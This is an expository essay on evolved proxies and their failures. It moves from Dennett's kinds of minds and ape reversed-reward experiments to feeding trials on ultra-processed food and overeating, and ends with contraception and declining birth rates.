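*Darwinian creatures* have fixed responses. Mutation and recombination supply the variations, and natural selection does the testing.

*Skinnerian creatures*, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, also learn from rewards, as the lever-pressing rats did. This works only if they are born with reward signals that favour useful actions. Dennett notes that a creature with its reward and punishment signals reversed would be doomed.

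*Popperian creatures* reject bad actions before performing them. The philosopher Karl Popper said that this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The creature needs inner information about the world, but that information need not resemble the world, just as a trainee pilot can learn what to do in a crisis from a flight simulator or, less effectively, from a book. Feelings can also rule out actions. A baby that has just learned to crawl refuses to cross a strong sheet of glass over a drop, even if it has never fallen and its mother is beckoning from the other side.

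*Gregorian creatures* think with tools they get from their culture. Dennett named them after the psychologist Richard Gregory, who pointed out that a pair of scissors is a product of intelligence and also makes its user more capable. Words are the most important of these tools because they let people use what others have already worked out.

Each kind is a subset of the one before, so a human being is all four at once.

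### What corrects a mistake on each floor

Suppose a smell that used to mean food now comes from a bait that kills one visitor in five and hurts the rest (the numbers are invented). A Darwinian creature can't learn to avoid the bait, so it keeps coming back, and its chance of surviving ten visits is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Its lineage can still improve if individuals that happen to like the smell less leave more young. A Skinnerian creature that gives up after three painful visits has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of surviving them. A Popperian creature that can foresee the pain can avoid the bait without ever visiting it. A Gregorian creature can stay away because it has the concept of poison and someone has told it that the bait is poisoned, even if nobody it knows has ever tried it.

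Dennett uses a toy vehicle to illustrate how simple trackers fail. The vehicle has two light sensors, each wired to the motor on the opposite side. The sensor nearer a lamp drives its motor faster, which turns the vehicle towards the light until it hits the lamp or circles tightly around it. A creature like this, once fooled, "trundles to its misfortune without any appreciation of its folly". Real moths don't seem to steer towards a lamp in this way, but they don't appear to monitor their own success either.

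The bait is an easy case because it hurts. If it were sweet, harmless and had no food value, a Skinnerian creature would find every visit rewarding and come more often. A Popperian creature would imagine the sweetness and decide to go. Neither could discover the problem, because each judges results by the same inherited signals that the bait exploits. Selection could still change those signals over generations, and a Gregorian creature could learn the concept of a calorie, but the bait would still taste as sweet to it. Creatures on the upper floors are therefore much better at correcting mistakes about how to get a reward than at correcting what they find rewarding.

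Testing actions in advance can even preserve a mistake. The glass over the drop is safe, but a baby that always refuses to cross it will never find out. Likewise, if researchers make a rat sick after it eats a new food, the rat will avoid that food even though it was harmless. A creature that tried again anyway would learn sooner that the glass and the food are safe.

### Pointing at the smaller pile

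An experiment published in 1995 by the psychologists Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson seems to show the top two floors of Dennett's tower in chimpanzees. *How the Great Apes Perform on the Reversed Contingency Task* (Vlamings, Uher and Call, 2006) describes the set-up. A chimpanzee pointed to one of two amounts of food. The experimenter gave that amount to a second chimpanzee and the other amount to the one that had pointed, so it had to point to the smaller amount to get the larger one. Both chimpanzees tested in this role kept pointing to the larger amount.

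The chimpanzees' failure did not depend on the presence of a rival. In *Quantity-based interference and symbolic representations in chimpanzees*, Boysen, Berntson and colleagues (1996) tested five chimpanzees with candy and no partner, taking away whichever pile the animal chose. They still failed, and according to Vlamings and colleagues they were still choosing the larger pile after 400 trials. They did worse when the piles differed more in size, even though that was when they had most to gain by choosing the smaller pile.

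These chimpanzees had already learned what Arabic numerals stand for. When Boysen and colleagues replaced the candy with numerals but kept the rule, so that pointing to a 2 rather than a 5 got the chimpanzee five candies, all five animals immediately began to choose the smaller number more often.

In this task, the size of the pile is a misleading cue, although reaching for the bigger pile gets an animal more food almost everywhere else. A Skinnerian creature should eventually learn to point to the smaller pile because that gets it more candy, and a Popperian one should do so as soon as it understands the rule. The chimpanzees did neither when choosing between piles of candy. But they improved immediately when numerals replaced the candy, whereas they should have needed more practice if they had learned nothing from the candy trials. This suggests that they already knew the rule but could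 not act on it while looking at candy. Boysen and Berntson proposed a similar explanation, that the animals had learned what to do but the sight of the larger pile interfered.

If this is right, an animal has to work out the better action and also stop itself from doing the more tempting one. Dennett's tower has no separate place for this ability to resist temptation.

### Why numerals helped

Numerals could have helped by adding something, such as a more abstract way of thinking about quantity, or just by removing the sight of food. Boysen, Mukobi and Berntson (1999), in *Overcoming response bias using symbolic representations of number by chimpanzees*, found evidence for the first explanation by offering mixed pairs, each made up of a numeral and a pile of candy. The chimpanzees chose correctly more often than chance, and about as well as they did with two numerals, but they again did worse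 than chance with two piles of candy. An animal that always pointed at visible candy would be right only half the time if the candy was the smaller amount in half the mixed pairs. So the chimpanzees could resist pointing at a single visible pile, and they seem more inclined to compare amounts when there is a numeral beside it.

The temptation explanation also has support. Boysen, Berntson and Mukobi (2001) used candies of two sizes and found that chimpanzees generally pointed to the pile with more candy by mass, and were influenced more by the size of the pieces than by their number. This looks more like attraction to big pieces of food than a counting mistake. Human children have similar trouble. Vlamings and colleagues cite a study in which three-year-olds found it hard not to reach for the larger amount, and another, involving no arithmetic, in which children who had to wait for a treat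 did better when they saw a picture of it instead of the real thing.

The two explanations are compatible, and in either case the numerals fit Gregory's idea of a tool quite well. Clark (2006) uses "cognitive niche" for a structure that animals build and that makes some problem easier to think about, and treats language and other material symbols as an example. But people invented these numerals and taught them to the chimpanzees. *Primate Numerical Competence* (Boysen and Hallberg) likewise attributes such skills to human teaching in captivity.

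How much the animals understood is also uncertain. Hutchins (2008) argues that chimpanzees who take part in human practices can appear to think with symbols when their behaviour depends on non-symbolic representations. In the candy task, a chimpanzee needs to know only that one mark goes with more food than another. Coloured lids could also indicate which option has more food, so they are a useful comparison.

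### Apes that managed without numerals

Vlamings and colleagues made this comparison with 18 apes at Leipzig Zoo: four chimpanzees, four bonobos, five gorillas and five orangutans. The apes first learned which of three coloured lids covered no raisins, one raisin and four raisins. They then had 30 sessions in which they always received the dish they did not choose. Some dishes were open and some had lids, and the apes chose either between one raisin and four or between none and four. Each ape had 120 trials of each kind.

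All four species began by choosing the larger amount and improved with practice. By the last ten sessions, two chimpanzees, two bonobos and two orangutans were reliably choosing the smaller amount in all four conditions, and a gorilla was doing so in three. The chimpanzees' scores for those sessions show how much members of one species can differ. Each score is the percentage of 40 trials in which the animal chose the smaller amount.

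| Chimpanzee | Open, 1 or 4 | Open, 0 or 4 | Lids, 1 or 4 | Lids, 0 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandra | 100 | 97.5 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
| Dorien | 90 | 92.5 | 90 | 97.5 |
| Frodo | 45 | 20 | 60 | 57.5 |
| Jahaga | 25 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 2.5 |

After 20 sessions of practice, with open dishes and a choice between nothing and four raisins, Jahaga pointed to the raisins 39 times out of 40 and got nothing each time. An animal that hadn't understood the task would score about 50%, so a score this low indicates a strong pull towards food, or towards the lid that stood for it.

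Sandra and Dorien show that a chimpanzee can resist visible food without numerals. But their success is not clear evidence of an inner model, because the apes improved over many sessions, as animals that learn from results would be expected to. Boysen's chimpanzees, by contrast, switched strategy as soon as they saw numerals.

Lids improved the apes' scores overall, though not in the first ten sessions. This supports the idea that hiding the food reduces the temptation. The experiment is a weak test of whether numerals do anything more, because the apes had learned the colours by choosing the lid with the most raisins and had to unlearn that choice. Teaching apes the colours as labels, without rewarding them for choosing the largest amount, would make the comparison with numerals fairer.

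Animals may also fail the task because it rewards mistakes. In the original version, a chimpanzee that points to four candies still receives one. Japanese macaques choosing between one raisin and four failed until choosing four brought them nothing, and then learned readily. The same change did not help cotton-top tamarins. Squirrel monkeys needed both this change and a time-out after each mistake, but afterwards they could also do the original task.

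When one dish was empty, the apes got nothing if they pointed to the raisins, which is a stronger punishment than getting one raisin instead of four. Yet they found this choice harder than the one between one raisin and four, so weak punishment can't fully explain their mistakes. Apparently it is very hard for them to point to an empty dish when there is food beside it.

The same difference appeared when lids hid the food, and Vlamings and colleagues took this as evidence that the apes were thinking about the hidden amounts. The apes' colour training could explain it more simply. In that training, the lid for one raisin was the right choice whenever the alternative was the lid for none, while choosing the lid for none never earned a reward. That history could make the "none" lid harder to choose later, even for an ape that had no idea what was underneath.

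Two orangutans in an earlier experiment by Shumaker and colleagues solved the task within 7 and 14 sessions. Shumaker's group suggested that orangutans are less impulsive because they live mostly alone and compete less for food. But the two had shown no initial preference for the larger amount, so they had little to resist, and the Leipzig orangutans did no better than the other apes. Rhesus macaques in another study also learned the standard task, after an average of 1,087 trials. Self-control in this task therefore depends heavily on the individual and its training, so it would be a mistake to rank species by it.

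### A tower at the bottom and a network above

In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith accepts part of Dennett's picture. He asks which abilities evolve only in animals that already have some other ability, since only those abilities form a tower. He finds such an order near the bottom, but adds a level that Dennett left out. The "Humean" creatures at this level learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food, but do not learn from the results of their own actions.

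This kind of learning is easy to build. Suppose the smell of food already makes a neuron fire, and the sound of a bell is only weakly connected to that neuron. If the bell and the smell keep occurring together, the bell's connection is active when the neuron fires. Such connections grow stronger when both ends are active at once, so eventually the bell alone makes the neuron fire. Learning from consequences also requires some way for good results to change what the creature does next. A creature that only learns predictions may discover that food follows whenever a lever goes down, but this gives it no reason to press the lever.

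The distribution of the two abilities across animals fits this difference. Godfrey-Smith relies on a 2013 review by Perry, Barron and Cheng, which found predictive learning in most of the animal groups it covered, including a nematode worm with 302 neurons. The review listed learning from consequences in far fewer groups, all of which could also learn predictions. It listed spiders and wasps only for predictive learning. These gaps may exist partly because nobody has done or published the relevant experiments, and some researchers doubt that the two kinds of learning can be cleanly separated.

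Above the Skinnerian floor, Godfrey-Smith sees several routes that can diverge and rejoin:

- *Abstraction.* Bees that have learned to choose the larger of two shapes can apply the rule to new sizes.
- *Mapping.* Honeybees find their way home even after researchers move them and disturb their internal clocks. Rats have brain cells that represent places.
- *Copying.* Tortoises and stingrays, which have little social life, can learn by imitation.
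- *Causal reasoning.* An animal that sees the wind shake fruit from a branch might realise that it could shake the branch itself. In a puzzle-box test of this kind of insight, two-year-old children succeeded and New Caledonian crows did not.

If bees can map and abstract but have no rich idea of cause, they can't be ranked above or below crows on a single scale. The chimpanzees in the candy task can't be placed on a single scale either. Their success with numerals shows that they could compare quantities, but the sight of food still controlled their choice.

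Copying is a particular problem for Dennett's top floors, because it is found in animals that may have no inner testing at all. A model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers also shows that culture does not automatically correct mistakes. Suppose the right behaviour brings an animal a benefit of 10, but working it out alone uses up 2, leaving 8 (the numbers are again invented). A copier avoids that loss, but gets the 10 only if the behaviour it copies is still right. While copiers are rare, most of what they copy is up to date, so they average more than 8 and spread. As they spread, fewer animals are left to notice when the world changes, and more of the copied behaviour is out of date. Copiers stop gaining ground when the behaviour they copy is right only 80% of the time, because they then average 8 too. The population as a whole then does no better than it did before there was any copying.

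### Where the Popperian floor begins

Dennett and Godfrey-Smith disagree about which animals can test actions in their heads. Dennett includes mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and even many invertebrates, and thinks that purely Skinnerian creatures, if there are any, are simple ones such as sea slugs. He cites latent learning as evidence for rats. Rats that had explored a maze with no food in it were later much better at finding a reward there than rats new to the maze. They had learned the layout before any reward could reinforce their behaviour.

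Godfrey-Smith replies that this definition is too broad. If an animal is Popperian whenever information from its surroundings helps it choose what to do first, then Pavlov's dogs qualify. The stricter definition requires the animal to consider an action, work out what would follow and reject the action if the result is bad. People can do this, and possibly some other mammals and birds can too.

The stricter definition is better here because it picks out the animals that could catch a misleading cue before acting on it, though it leaves many results in between. In an experiment that Godfrey-Smith describes, rats drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime flavours. Some then drank lime without sugar, and these rats later preferred orange more strongly than rats whose lime drink had been sweet. They had evidently come to associate the sugar more with orange, without tasting orange again. This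 kind of learning is useful for correcting a cue, but it did not require the rats to imagine any action.

### Tomasello's stages

The psychologist Michael Tomasello's *The Evolution of Agency* (2022) classifies minds by how animals control their decisions. Tomasello uses living animals as models of human ancestors. Lizards stand for early vertebrates that pursue goals and can hold back from acting. Squirrels stand for early mammals that also weigh possible plans. Great apes stand for rational agents that can monitor and revise their own decision-making. Humans add shared goals and norms.

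Tomasello's scheme includes self-control, which Dennett's leaves out, and it starts with animals that have goals, whereas a Skinnerian creature could repeat rewarded acts without representing any goal. But the candy task fits the scheme only loosely. A rational agent that monitors its decisions should notice that pointing to raisins keeps getting it nothing, and Sandra may have noticed this while Jahaga did not. If a stage fits one chimpanzee but not another from the same zoo, it describes at best what the species can do under good conditions. Tomasello's stages also follow only the line that led to humans, so they are of little use for understanding bees or octopuses, whose abilities evolved largely on separate branches.

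### Steps, degrees or separate dimensions

In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett calls the tower "outrageously oversimplified" and says that different lineages no doubt took the steps in overlapping and uneven ways. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, a reply to the philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck, Dennett (2018) describes the four kinds as "just cartoons or caricatures of actual kinds of minds". He says he wants to keep gradualism while marking the plateaus where something important has changed. He concedes that he had said too little about how one kind of creature could evolve into the next, and sketches an answer. An animal might begin to rank its options by an immediate feeling of attraction or disgust, long before it could model their consequences. A rat that avoids a food after one bout of sickness is partway there. Dennett regards what it has as a crude substitute for a model that involves more understanding,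 and researchers can easily fool the rat.

This is a good defence against the complaint that real animals don't fit neatly on one floor, since a caricature can exaggerate the difference between learning and planning. It is weaker against Godfrey-Smith's point about order, because the tower also implies that abilities on a higher floor depend on the floors below, and copying does not seem to depend on inner testing.

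The bottom of Dennett's tower looks like a series of steps. Learning from consequences requires a mechanism that a fixed response lacks, and researchers have so far found it only in animals that can also learn predictions. Between this Skinnerian level and full planning, Dennett's intermediate cases make differences of degree plausible, but separate dimensions describe the evidence better than either steps or degrees on one scale. An animal can be good at mapping but poor at causal reasoning, or able to compare quantities but unable to resist the larger one. Capacities may still vary by small amounts along each dimension, as the mild form of gradualism holds, but these cases fit poorly with the stronger form, in which a single mechanism grows.

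None of these dimensions measures whether an animal knows that what it wants no longer matches what that want evolved to secure. Boysen's chimpanzees got more candy by using numerals, which corrected a mistake in how they pursued it but gave them no reason to doubt that more candy was better.

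## Junk food and human appetite

People share the chimpanzees' taste for candy. The usual account of junk food is that human appetites evolved when food was scarce and lead people to overeat now that food is plentiful. This is an example of evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that suited past conditions does harm in present ones. Feeding trials have tested part of this account by giving people controlled diets and weighing what they leave. Some modern diets make people eat more, but it is surprisingly hard to show that better taste is the reason.

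### How a meal starts and ends

Sweetness indicates sugar, which supplies energy, and saltiness indicates sodium, which the body needs but cannot make. People notice fat partly through its smell and texture, and it supplies about 9 kilocalories (kcal) per gram, compared with 4 for sugar or protein. No single taste indicates a food's energy density (its energy per gram), but people can learn to judge it from cues like these. When food was hard to get, each cue would have been a useful proxy for something worth eating.

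Other signals end the meal. The stomach stretches, and the gut releases hormones such as PYY, which suppresses appetite. These signals take time to build up and depend partly on what happens in the mouth. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) explain in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* that texture affects how big a bite people take, how often they chew and how long the food stays in the mouth. People who eat quickly tend to eat more before they feel full.

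Soft food can therefore outrun the signals to stop, and so can energy-dense food, which takes up less room in the stomach for the same energy. Combining ingredients may have an effect too. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, cite experiments in which people found foods like croissants, with similar amounts of energy from fat and carbohydrate, more rewarding than foods like cheese or pretzels, which supply the same energy mainly from one or the other. They measure the mixture with a blend index:

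1 − |2*x* − 1|

Here *x* is carbohydrate's share of the energy from carbohydrate and fat together. A food with an even split scores 1, and one that gets 90% of this energy from carbohydrate scores 0.2.

### Four weeks on a hospital ward

Most of the trials compare diets by how processed they are, usually with a classification called NOVA. Its top category, ultra-processed food, covers industrial products made largely from cheap extracted ingredients and additives. The category is broader than junk food. ABC News' *Is it the food or how it's processed?* (2026) points out that whole-grain bread, yogurt and tofu can also count as highly processed.

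*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known trial. Ten men and ten women lived on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for 28 days. Each spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order with no break between. The meals and snacks supplied about twice the energy the participants needed, and they could eat as much or as little as they liked. As served, the two sets of meals had similar amounts of energy, carbohydrate, fat, sugar, sodium and fibre.

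People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. The extra calories included 280 from carbohydrate and 230 from fat, while protein intake hardly changed. On average, people gained 0.9 kg on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kg on the other.

Participants didn't rate the ultra-processed meals as significantly more pleasant, and they reported similar hunger and fullness on both diets. The pleasantness ratings are weak evidence, because people gave them after the first bite and on only four days. But people ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 kcal a minute. If fullness lagged ten minutes behind eating (an invented figure), they would eat an extra 170 kcal per meal before feeling full, and three such meals would account for the whole difference in daily intake. People whose eating speed differed more between the diets also tended to show a bigger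 difference in intake, although the correlation was moderate.

The ultra-processed and unprocessed meals had the same average energy density only when drinks were counted. The ultra-processed meals were low in fibre, so the researchers dissolved fibre supplements in the drinks, which also lowered the meals' average energy density. But drinks do little to fill people up, and without them the ultra-processed meals contained 1.96 kcal per gram, compared with 1.06 for the unprocessed meals. The trial is therefore good evidence that one whole diet led people to eat more than another, but it can't show that processing was the reason.

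Protein may also have contributed. The ultra-processed diet had slightly less protein per calorie, so people may have kept eating to get their usual amount. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most about half of the difference. *Short-term effects of high-protein, lower-carbohydrate ultra-processed foods on human energy balance* provides direct but short-term evidence. The 21 adults in the trial spent 54 hours on each diet and ate 196 kcal a day less when their ultra-processed food was 30% protein rather than 13%, though they still took in more energy than they used.

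Critics also doubt that the effect would have lasted. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by 25.5 kcal a day, and Rutigliani, Balagtas and Mattes (2026), in *A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake*, project that the difference between the diets would have disappeared within another two weeks. Their projection assumes that intake would have kept falling at the same rate, and it ignores a smaller fall of 7.7 kcal a day on the unprocessed diet, which may have been due to chance. If both falls had continued, the difference would have taken about three more weeks to disappear. In the second week of each diet, the difference was still 459 kcal a day.

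Each person spent one day a week in a sealed chamber that measured energy use, eating from a menu not used on other days. On chamber days they ate almost the same amount on both diets, 2,651 and 2,627 kcal. Either the chamber changed how people ate or the effect depends on the particular meals.

### Trials since 2019

A Japanese trial by Hamano and colleagues found an even larger effect in nine overweight men, who spent a week on each diet in hospital. The food policy writer Nestle (2024) reports a difference of 813 kcal a day, which Hamano's team attributed to less chewing. Rutigliani and colleagues object that the difference varied from day to day and was trivial by the end of the week.

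Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, tested a healthier ultra-processed diet for longer. They recruited 55 staff of a London hospital group, 50 of them women, who were overweight or obese and already got about two thirds of their energy from ultra-processed food. Each participant was to eat a minimally processed diet for eight weeks and an ultra-processed one for another eight, with a four-week break in between. Both diets followed British healthy-eating guidelines. The team delivered all the food to participants' homes, with the ultra-processed products in their normal packaging.

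People lost weight on both diets, 2.06% on the minimally processed one and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. Dicken and colleagues think even the ultra-processed diet was better than what these people normally ate. From the changes in body composition, they estimate that people's daily energy deficit was about 170 kcal larger on the minimally processed diet. That is a much smaller effect than in the ward, though the difference in intake was 327 kcal a day according to people's own food records.

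The result is harder to interpret because ten people dropped out while on the minimally processed diet and none while on the ultra-processed one. People also rated the minimally processed food lower for flavour and taste, so some may have lost weight because they liked it less. The difference between diets came mainly from the first eight weeks, after which people followed the diets less closely.

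Three trials covered by Rutigliani and colleagues complicate the picture further:

- Preston and colleagues (2025) gave 43 men each diet for three weeks. The men lost weight on the minimally processed diet and did not gain on the other, although their recorded energy intake was no different.
- Macena and colleagues (2025) advised adults with obesity to get no more than 5% of their energy from ultra-processed food. After a year they were getting about 14%, compared with 20% in the control group, and the two groups had lost similar amounts of weight.
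- Jardim and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce ultra-processed food in the diets of 167 Brazilian children for nine months. The children cut out about one item a day, and it made no difference to their body mass index.

The last two trials reveal little about how the food affects appetite, because people barely changed what they ate. These trials do show how hard it is to change one's diet. Rutigliani and colleagues conclude that the trials as a whole don't establish that processed food causes obesity. That is fair, since obesity takes years to develop, but it is a less convincing reason to doubt the short-term effect on intake, because the ward trials measured food most carefully and found the largest differences.

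### Processing, energy density or eating speed

Hall then designed a second NIH trial to separate some of the possible causes. Each person spent a week on each of four diets, which differed in energy density and in how much of the energy came from "hyper-palatable" foods. Researchers define these foods by what they contain, such as high levels of both fat and sugar or both fat and salt, not by whether people say they like them. *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods* (Hall, 2024) presented interim results from 18 of the 36 planned participants.

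| Diet | Energy density without drinks (kcal/g) | Energy from hyper-palatable foods | Extra intake (kcal a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0.99 | 53% | (baseline) |
| Ultra-processed, dense, more hyper-palatable | 1.95 | 74% | about 1,000 |
| Ultra-processed, dense, less hyper-palatable | 1.90 | 56% | about 800 |
| Ultra-processed, less dense, less hyper-palatable | 1.01 | 55% | about 170 |

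Most of the effect disappeared when energy density fell, even though the food was still ultra-processed. The remaining 170 kcal could be due to chance, as could the 200 kcal difference between the two dense diets. Hall told Liebman of the magazine *Nutrition Action* that the least fattening ultra-processed diet still contained many dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers, so additives don't seem very important for overeating. The diets varied little in how much hyper-palatable food they contained. Even in the minimally processed meals, such foods supplied more than half the energy, so the study is a weak test of whether they matter.

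Eating speed did not differ significantly between these four diets, but Forde and colleagues showed that it can affect intake on its own. They gave 41 people two diets that were both about 95% ultra-processed, one with textures that people eat slowly and the other with textures that they eat quickly. The diets had the same energy density, and people liked them equally. Over two weeks, people ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet, and the difference did not shrink with time. The total difference equals the energy in a little over half a kilogram of body fat, close to the 0.43 kg that people lost on the slow diet. The fast diet had more fat (33% of its energy, compared with 22%), so texture may not explain the whole difference in intake.

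Texture has a similar effect on unprocessed food. *Ultra-Processed Foods in Early Life* describes experiments by Teo and colleagues in which people ate more when a meal's texture let them eat faster, whether the meal was ultra-processed or minimally processed. In *The sustained effect of texture-based eating rate on food intake*, an 11-day trial, people who ate less because the texture slowed their eating did not make up for it later.

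So energy density and eating speed can each change intake while the degree of processing stays the same. No trial has yet shown that processing has a large effect on intake when both are equal. Processing could still affect the body in other ways. Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge*, reports a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than another meal with nearly identical nutrients, but this finding is about metabolism, not how much people choose to eat.

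### Appetite is not blind to calories

Brunstrom and colleagues reanalysed the meals in the 2019 trial and found that all 20 people ate a greater weight of food on the unprocessed diet than on the ultra-processed one. Excluding drinks and snacks, they ate an average of 666 g per meal on the unprocessed diet, 57% more than the 424 g they ate on the ultra-processed diet. This is evidence against one simple explanation for the effect of energy density, which is that people eat a fixed amount of food and ignore how much energy it contains.

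These figures give a rough measure of how well appetite compensates for lower energy density. If people had eaten 424 g of the unprocessed food, which contained 1.08 kcal per gram, they would have got 457 kcal per meal, 373 fewer than the 830 they got on the ultra-processed diet. They got 719, so they made up about 70% of the shortfall. In other studies, people compensate poorly when researchers secretly change the energy density of a meal. Perhaps people judge energy content from the look and taste of familiar foods, and misjudge it when those cues are misleading.

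Brunstrom and colleagues propose that people also look for vitamins and minerals, and so fill up on fruit and vegetables, which supply less energy. They call this a form of "nutritional intelligence". This challenges the idea that human appetite is simply a drive for as many calories as possible, but the evidence is indirect. People ate 99% of the blueberries they were given and only 25% of the side salad, so a liking for sweet things could explain at least part of the pattern.

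### Is junk food a supernormal stimulus?

Barrett, in *Supernormal Stimuli*, applies Tinbergen's term to sugary drinks and French fries, and Grinde and Husselman (2022), in *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation*, apply it to chocolate. The term fits only if people respond more strongly to these products than to any natural food. Whether they do depends on whether we measure the response by the weight of food eaten or by its energy. People in the 2019 trial ate more of the unprocessed food by weight, but they took in more energy from the ultra-processed food. Because the ultra-processed food also contained more energy per mouthful, the higher energy intake alone does not show that people preferred it.

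A better test would resemble the one in which cichlids chose among 3D-printed shells. Researchers could vary one feature, such as sweetness or the balance of fat and carbohydrate, within and beyond the range found in natural foods. They could then record which version people chose, or how hard people would work for each. The natural foods should include the most attractive ones, such as ripe fruit, honey and nuts. If people still preferred a version outside the natural range, the label "supernormal" would be justified.

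The blend of fat and carbohydrate is a promising candidate for a supernormal stimulus, since few wild foods are rich in both. But croissants, cheese and pretzels are all human inventions, so experiments with such foods don't show that the blend is more appealing than every natural food. People can also create the blend by combining unprocessed foods. At lunch and dinner in the 2019 trial, the individual unprocessed foods people ate had an average blend index of just over 0.4, but the meals they made from these foods scored over 0.7. The ultra-processed meals scored 0.82, so the gap between ultra-processed and unprocessed food was smaller for whole meals than for individual foods.

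Without a test like this, the only evidence that a food is supernormal is that people eat too much of it, so the label can't explain why they do. Barrett's examples of modern temptations range from candy to atomic bombs, and a concept that broad predicts little about any of them.

The comparison with an oversized egg is also imperfect, because the sweetness of a doughnut accurately signals energy, whereas a wooden egg gives a gull false information, as saccharin does to someone tasting it. Extra energy no longer benefits most eaters, so the link that fails is the later one, between energy and health, and recognising the food correctly doesn't prevent this. Even then, extra weight is not the same as lower reproductive fitness, and none of these trials measured how many descendants people had.

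### Price, income and differences between people

A universal, evolved taste for sugar and fat can't by itself explain who gains weight or when. Hall told Liebman that genetic differences account for 40–70% of the variation in body size among people in the same environment. This is compatible with mismatch, because a change in the food supply can affect some people far more than others.

The timing of the rise in obesity is also hard to explain by food processing. Rutigliani and colleagues note that obesity in the United States rose from about 12% to almost 35% between 1980 and 2016, while the share of ultra-processed food in the diet stayed within a few percentage points of its 1988 level. But people could have eaten more in total while the share stayed the same, and products within the category could have become softer, denser or cheaper. Hall gives more weight to the food supply. American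 farms produce about 15,000 kcal of corn, soy, wheat and rice per person per day. Most of it goes to animals, biofuel and exports, but some becomes cheap ingredients.

People also buy ultra-processed food because it is cheap and quick to prepare, which has nothing to do with ancient instincts. Someone with little money and half an hour to make dinner may choose a frozen pizza after careful thought. In the 2019 trial, the ingredients for 2,000 kcal a day cost $106 a week for the ultra-processed meals and $151, or 42% more, for the unprocessed ones. Participants paid nothing and did no cooking, so the result doesn't reflect price or convenience, two of the main reasons people choose ultra-processed food at home.

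Food that people eat more slowly need not cost much more, though. The ingredients for Forde and colleagues' slow diet cost €37 a day, €1 more than those for the fast diet. If that holds outside the laboratory, manufacturers could reduce overeating without making food much more expensive, provided people still bought it.

### The firm that searches and the person who eats

Food companies can search deliberately for recipes that people like. A developer can make several versions of a product, ask people to taste and rate them, and use the ratings to estimate which recipe they would like best. Suppose drinks with 8%, 10% and 12% sugar get average ratings of 60, 68 and 64 (again invented). A parabola through these points peaks at about 10.3%, so the developer can next try a sugar level that nobody has tasted yet. Liking for sugar peaks and then declines, unlike a gull's apparently open-ended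 preference for larger eggs.

Grinde and Husselman remark in passing, in a paper about art, that chocolate makers have fine-tuned their recipes for maximal effect. Hall and colleagues cite several writers, including Kessler and Moss, who suggest that companies engineer ultra-processed foods to have "supernormal appetitive properties". In their own trial, however, people ate more on the ultra-processed diet without rating the food as more pleasant, which gives some reason to doubt that taste alone explains the difference.

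A company could also arrive at soft, energy-dense products without understanding why they work. If it keeps the products that sell and drops the rest, foods that people finish quickly and buy again will tend to stay on the shelves. The company is deliberately pursuing sales, but this doesn't show that it set out to defeat the signals that end a meal. Showing that would require records of companies measuring fullness or eating speed and choosing the recipe that made people eat more. It is becoming harder for companies to plead ignorance, though, since IFT's *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research*, published for food technologists, asks which features of a food's design trigger excess intake.

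Like food companies, predators that copy fireflies' flashes exploit another animal's proxy, but selection shaped the predators' signals, and they don't need to understand how those signals work. A company's researchers can recognize that they can exploit a customer's taste, even though the customer may be thinking only about what to eat.

How deliberately people eat junk food varies. In Dicken and colleagues' trial, people reported better control over their cravings after the minimally processed diet than after the ultra-processed one, which suggests that some eating on the ultra-processed diet was hard to resist. But craving a food is different from eating it out of habit, and none of these trials used a devaluation test that could distinguish habit from choice. The 2019 trial also kept participants from noticing changes in their weight, one of the main consequences of what they ate, by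 having them wear loose clothing and not telling them the results of their daily morning weigh-ins.

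## Contraception and falling birth rates

A couple who use a condom know that sex can lead to conception, and they deliberately prevent it because they want only the pleasure. This separates a proxy from reproduction more clearly than any earlier case. The moth at the lamp misjudges which way is up, and people in the feeding trials ate more without intending to.

Contraceptive use also passes an everyday version of the devaluation test. Couples usually stop using contraception when they decide they want a child, and many start again once they have enough children, so their use of it is goal-directed and not just a habit.

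Still, sex can serve evolved functions other than conception, and contraception does not block them all. *Self-Deception about Fecundity in Women* notes that the females of some primates, including humans, are sexually receptive well beyond their fertile days, and that this can bring advantages such as assuring a partner of his paternity. Contraception doesn't always reduce the number of children either. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) points out that contraceptive users in sub-Saharan Africa often have more children than non-users. They may be spacing births, which can help each child survive. Small families seem to conflict with fitness more than contraception itself does.

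### Small families before the pill

French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, long before anyone had a reliable contraceptive. Colleran notes that withdrawal has been critical in many fertility declines, and that all populations have probably tried to control their reproduction. Withdrawal reduces a couple's pleasure, so people who practised it were giving up part of the proxy to avoid having a child. A wish for fewer children must therefore have been a motive in its own right. Modern methods made that wish much easier to satisfy.

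Econlib's *Who Wants More* (2007) quotes an argument that humans have innate drives to have sex and to nurture children once they arrive, but no predisposition to have a particular number. In preliterate societies, breastfeeding suppresses fertility, which spaces pregnancies several years apart without anyone planning it. If the argument is right, our ancestors had little need for a separate desire for many children, because sex produced them and nurturing kept them alive.

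Death rates and birth rates fall as economies develop, a change demographers call the demographic transition. In the usual account, death rates fall first, and parents then have fewer children because more of them survive. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* found a different order there. It used a statistical test of whether fertility helps to predict mortality or the reverse, and changes in fertility came first, as they also seem to have done in nineteenth-century England and France. Such a test cannot establish causes, but it suggests that better child survival did not always start the decline in birth rates.

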